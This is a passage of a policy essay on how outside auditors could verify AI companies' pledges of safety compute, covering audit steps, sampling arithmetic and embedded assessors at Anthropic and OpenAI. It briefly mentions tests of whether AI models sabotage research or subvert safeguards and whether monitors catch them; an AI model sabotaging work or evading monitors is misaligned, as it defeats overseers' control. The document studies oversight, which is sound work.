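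Companies may also be more willing to publish once a competitor has done so. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart of how well the company's models, going back to GPT-3.5, predicted text at the end of pre-training. Kaplan responded a month later with the same chart for Anthropic, and wrote that labs rarely share such data. Competitors can arguably learn more from these charts than from the share of resources a company spends on safety.

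### Spending and results

A report of inputs can reward waste, because a more efficient method lowers the safety share and a pointless experiment raises it.

A common suggestion is to report results alongside resources. One measure that Chan and colleagues propose is the share of sabotage attempts a company's monitors catch when the company tells an AI to sabotage research in a sealed copy of its systems. If the monitors caught 60% of attempts last year and 80% this year with the same compute, the safety team has made progress that its share of compute doesn't show. However, the experiment can't measure how often an AI would attempt sabotage without being told to.

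Some results are easy to misread. Park's summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, gives Anthropic's figures for August 2026: monitors covered 100% of its agents' actions and blocked 0.002% of them, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss most of their misbehaviour. Park suggests that Anthropic also publish how often its monitors catch known misbehaviour. Incident counts are also easy to misread, because a company that looks harder will find more incidents.

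The report can't list results in place of resources, because long-term alignment research may produce nothing measurable for years. A company that promised compute still has to provide it, even if its models score well on a sabotage test.

### The incentive to relabel

Publishing a safety share gives companies a reason to relabel other work as safety, as green labels did for fund managers. The original definition and the random sample limit this relabeling but don't remove the incentive. Dean and Larsen also propose that each company state explicitly that it isn't using the loopholes that worry them most, such as unlisted outside chips and misclassified capabilities work. Executives can easily leave a loophole unmentioned, but most would hesitate to sign a statement they know is false.

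Having to sign a statement also gives the chief executive and the board a reason to investigate first. This is less effective when executives are willing to lie, or when a research team mislabels its jobs without telling the company's leaders.

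## Having outsiders verify the figures

An executive can sign a report in good faith and still be wrong, so someone outside the company needs to check the figures. According to Lifland, auditors have to confirm both that the company used the compute they can see in the way it claims and that there is no compute they can't see. These two checks need different evidence, because an auditor could read the code of every job in the log without learning about a data centre that isn't in it.

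### The steps of an audit

| Step | What the auditor compares | Misstatement it can catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconcile the chips | Hours in the log with the chips the company owns and rents | Chips missing from the total, which make safety's share look bigger |
| Re-classify a sample of jobs | The company's labels with the code and data | Capabilities work under a safety label |
| Interview staff | What teams remember receiving with what the log credits to them | Chips that a safety team reserved but never got to use, or an old team with a new name |
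| Check bills and power use | Invoices and electricity with the reported activity | Jobs that never entered the log, and outside chips that never entered the inventory |

Suppose a company has promised 8% of its R&D compute to safety research. For one quarter, it reports using 1 billion GPU-hours of compute, including 600 million for R&D. It reports that 54 million of those R&D hours, or 9.0%, went to safety research.

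A company needs about 458,000 H100-equivalents to supply 1,000 million GPU-hours in a quarter. If purchase records and cloud contracts list 500,000, the log is missing 92 million GPU-hours. If the company used all of those for capabilities R&D, safety's share was 7.8%, and the company fell short of its pledge.

A cheating company could also remove the extra chips from the records it hands over. Bills are harder to tamper with, because the utility or cloud company has its own copy. The missing 42,000 H100-equivalents would draw around 47 megawatts at OpenAI's average for the end of 2025, which was about 1.1 kilowatts each. If the chips are in somebody else's building, the auditor should look for payments for their use instead. Neither kind of bill would show whether a job had been mislabelled.

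Interviews work best if the auditor asks each team how much compute it got before showing the team the log. Members of OpenAI's Superalignment team could probably have told an auditor in an afternoon that they had far less than a fifth of the company's chips. Staff also know things the log doesn't record, such as that a new safety team is last year's product-testing team under another name.

### How many jobs to re-classify

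Re-classifying jobs is slow, so the auditor has to work from a sample, and it matters a lot where that sample is drawn. Suppose a tenth of the 54 million hours the company counts as safety research are really capabilities work, so the true safety share is 8.1%. The auditor could draw hours at random from all 600 million hours of R&D, look up the jobs they belong to, and count how many are safety research. Or the auditor could draw only from the 54 million and count how many are not safety research. The table shows the remaining error in the safety share, in percentage points, at 95% confidence.

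| GPU-hours drawn | From all R&D | Only from hours reported as safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | ±5.3 | ±0.5 |
| 400 | ±2.7 | ±0.3 |
| 1,600 | ±1.3 | ±0.13 |
| 6,400 | ±0.7 | ±0.07 |

A hundred draws from the hours claimed as safety research give a better answer than 6,400 from all R&D, because the auditor spends no time on other jobs.

An auditor who samples only the safety hours can't find R&D that the company filed under something else. Leaving out that R&D makes the base, total R&D hours, too small and the safety share too high. If a tenth of 310 million hours reported as serving customers were really capabilities R&D, the base would be 631 million hours and the reported 9.0% would fall to 8.6%. The auditor therefore also needs a sample from outside the base.

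Auditors need many more draws when the share is close to the pledged 8%. With 400 draws from the safety hours, the range is about 7.8% to 8.4%, so they can't tell whether the developer met its pledge. Settling the question would take about 2,800 draws, or 350 working days at an hour per draw, though less time if many draws land on the same large jobs. If two careful auditors can't agree on how to classify a tenth of the safety hours, they can only place the share between 8.1% and 9.0%, however many jobs they read.

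Companies won't want to hand over their code to auditors. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes auditors working instead through a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that limits what each side can see. Carly Tryens has defended this approach on the website of AVERI, an organisation that audits AI companies. To check safety compute, an auditor could run a classifier on the code inside the enclave and take away only the totals.

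### Dean and Larsen's 6%

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method of logging, classifying and disclosing isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. With additional measures, they estimate, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. Their summary of the estimate doesn't give a base for the 6%, and the usefulness of such an audit for checking a safety pledge depends on it:

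- If it means 6% of all compute, the error in the example is 60 million GPU-hours. That is more than the 54 million the company reported as safety research, so the true figure could be zero.
- If it means 6% of each category, the error in the safety hours is only 3.2 million. Safety's share is then between 8.5% and 9.5%, and the company has kept its promise.

Six per cent of all compute seems the more likely meaning, since Dean and Larsen mainly want to know how much capabilities work a company could hide. They discuss a cap of 15%. A company that used 21% of its compute for capabilities R&D would be breaking that cap, but it would still have slowed down a lot from the 64% in their example. An audit that could miss a difference of six points might be good enough to enforce a cap but nearly useless for checking a pledge.

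A company may have less incentive to cheat on a pledge than on a cap, though. A cap restricts the research the company most wants to do, so secretly breaking it could be worth billions. Keeping a promise to devote 8% to safety costs much less. The basic method might therefore be accurate enough, at least for a company that isn't trying hard to deceive anyone.

Auditors have to look at customer traffic, as well as the outside compute and mislabelled capabilities work that worry Dean and Larsen most. Lifland points out that a company could run capabilities R&D through a model it serves to the public. An auditor who only re-reads jobs labelled as safety would miss that.

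### What embedded assessors have done so far

Nobody seems to have published an outside audit of a developer's safety share. Embedded assessors come closest to having the necessary access. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders who see only a finished model would have missed incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. The argument is even stronger for resources, because nobody can tell from a finished model how many chips the safety team had.

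METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, is the most thorough so far. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on training compute, headcount and the use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, but that METR got more access than it had expected and kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

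METR saw some of the records that a safety auditor would need, but it used them to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, and Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, admitted that this made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

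Confidentiality could also limit an audit of safety compute. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute as an example of information that is too commercially sensitive to publish. But verifying a pledge requires much less public evidence than supporting an estimate of research speed does. An auditor could report, for example, that safety received between 7.8% and 8.4% of compute without revealing the number of chips or any code.

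METR's access let it find things that outsiders without it couldn't have found. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, but thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

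Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic miscounted the results of a survey about one of its models by treating a missing answer as a "no". An auditor of safety compute should check both whether a company has miscounted its jobs and whether it has rounded a share in a flattering direction.

METR has also assessed several companies at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR non-public information and access to its most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public report. METR designed the exercise to be repeated. The same format would work well for checking what share of its resources each company devotes to safety, because the same people could apply the same definition at every company.

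OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on that announcement, on terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and on two assessors' accounts: Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
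| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Model internals, which it analyses on its own platform | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |
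| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably a later test of its monitors | Versions of the model from that run, records of its attempts at tasks, and monitoring records | OpenAI's general protocol, which includes a disclosure period |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture things like deception | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | Its own report, subject to redactions and with no results on internal-only models |

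None of these assessments covers how much compute, staff or money OpenAI gives to safety. Apollo and METR will look at OpenAI's monitoring, but only to check whether it works.

Critics think the access is also too narrow for the subjects it does cover. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's but intends to do a fuller assessment in early 2027. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says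 OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, Nightingale's researchers think the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

OpenAI says the programme meets its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but says the programme falls short of what Altman promised. Nobody had defined "employee-like" access, so a developer can narrow a pledge of access much as it can narrow a pledge of compute.

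### Whether the assessors are independent and strong enough

A company that invites embedded assessors can also stop inviting them, so an assessor who embarrasses it may not get back in. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for its assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded staff. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

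METR's record is the best evidence against this worry. In its May review, METR wrote that Anthropic's evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low, though it agreed with that conclusion for other reasons. In November it disagreed about the warning threshold. An assessor afraid of losing its access would probably have kept quiet about both.

Financial auditors have a similar conflict of interest, because companies pay the firms that audit them. American law limits the damage by requiring listed companies to be audited and by having a separate board inspect the audit firms. AI assessors have no such board. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that external audits need credible standards and that industry-led standards or audits lack credibility. AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, is a small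 step in this direction. Transluce will use it to document the conditions it worked under.

A pooled industry fund could also pay for audits, an option that Miles Brundage of AVERI has raised for auditing on a larger scale. AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts credits from several developers for using their models.

Staffing is a more practical problem. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks have about 140 working days. At an hour per job, re-classifying 400 jobs would take 50 days, which is feasible, but the 2,800 draws needed in the close case could take more than twice as long as METR's whole assessment. AI can do much of the reading, and METR mostly used its free tokens from Anthropic for data analysis. If a pledge's auditor did the same, the company's own model would be classifying the company's jobs, so people should still re-read some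 of them.

Authority is harder to fix than staffing. Bank supervisors resemble embedded assessors in some ways. They have staff inside the largest banks, and they keep most of what they find secret. But a supervisor can demand records and order a bank to change what it does. An embedded assessor accepts much of the same secrecy without having those powers. Anthropic could decline METR's requests, and OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets any further access it asks for. (Powers don't help if nobody uses them in time. Supervisors had found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023.)

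Assessors can discourage refusals by publishing them. Transluce will report what it asked for, which requests OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. The same approach could work quite well for checking a pledge. If an auditor wrote that a company had refused to show its cloud contracts, readers would know not to trust the company's total, and the auditor wouldn't have revealed any trade secrets.

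*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. This condition would suit a pledge of resources badly. A company can't change how much compute it used last quarter, so the delay would only give it time to prepare an excuse. The delay is sensible for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit.

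### Attestations and whistleblowers

In OpenAI's pilot, attestation means that the company formally confirms something an assessor has heard from its staff. Apollo can't publish what it hears in those conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Suppose a researcher told an assessor that a safety team had received half the chips recorded for it in the log. To publish that, the assessor would have to find it in the records or ask the company to confirm it. A researcher who wasn't on the approved list couldn't even raise the matter privately, because Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone who isn't on the list.

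Having staff attest would be more useful for checking a pledge. Each quarter, the head of every safety team could sign a short statement of how many GPU-hours the team used and what for, and send it straight to the auditor. If the statements added up to 30 million hours and the company reported 54 million, the auditor would know to start with the 24-million-hour difference. Signing also makes it harder for a manager to go along with a false figure and later claim not to have noticed it. But team leaders usually don't know the company's total, and they may sign whatever the company wants if they fear losing their jobs.

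Whistleblower protection helps with that fear. It also covers things an audit can miss. An auditor asks about the clusters in the inventory and leaves after a few months, while an employee can report an unlisted cluster at any time. But the protection has to work in practice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable scores for quality but says the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

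California's SB 53 protects some employees who report violations to the authorities or inside the company, mainly those whose job is to deal with serious risks. The first person to notice that a training run has been mislabeled as safety work might be an engineer who schedules jobs on the cluster, and the law may not protect that engineer. As part of its pledge, a developer could close this gap itself by promising in writing never to enforce a confidentiality or non-disparagement agreement against anyone who talks to the auditor about the pledge.
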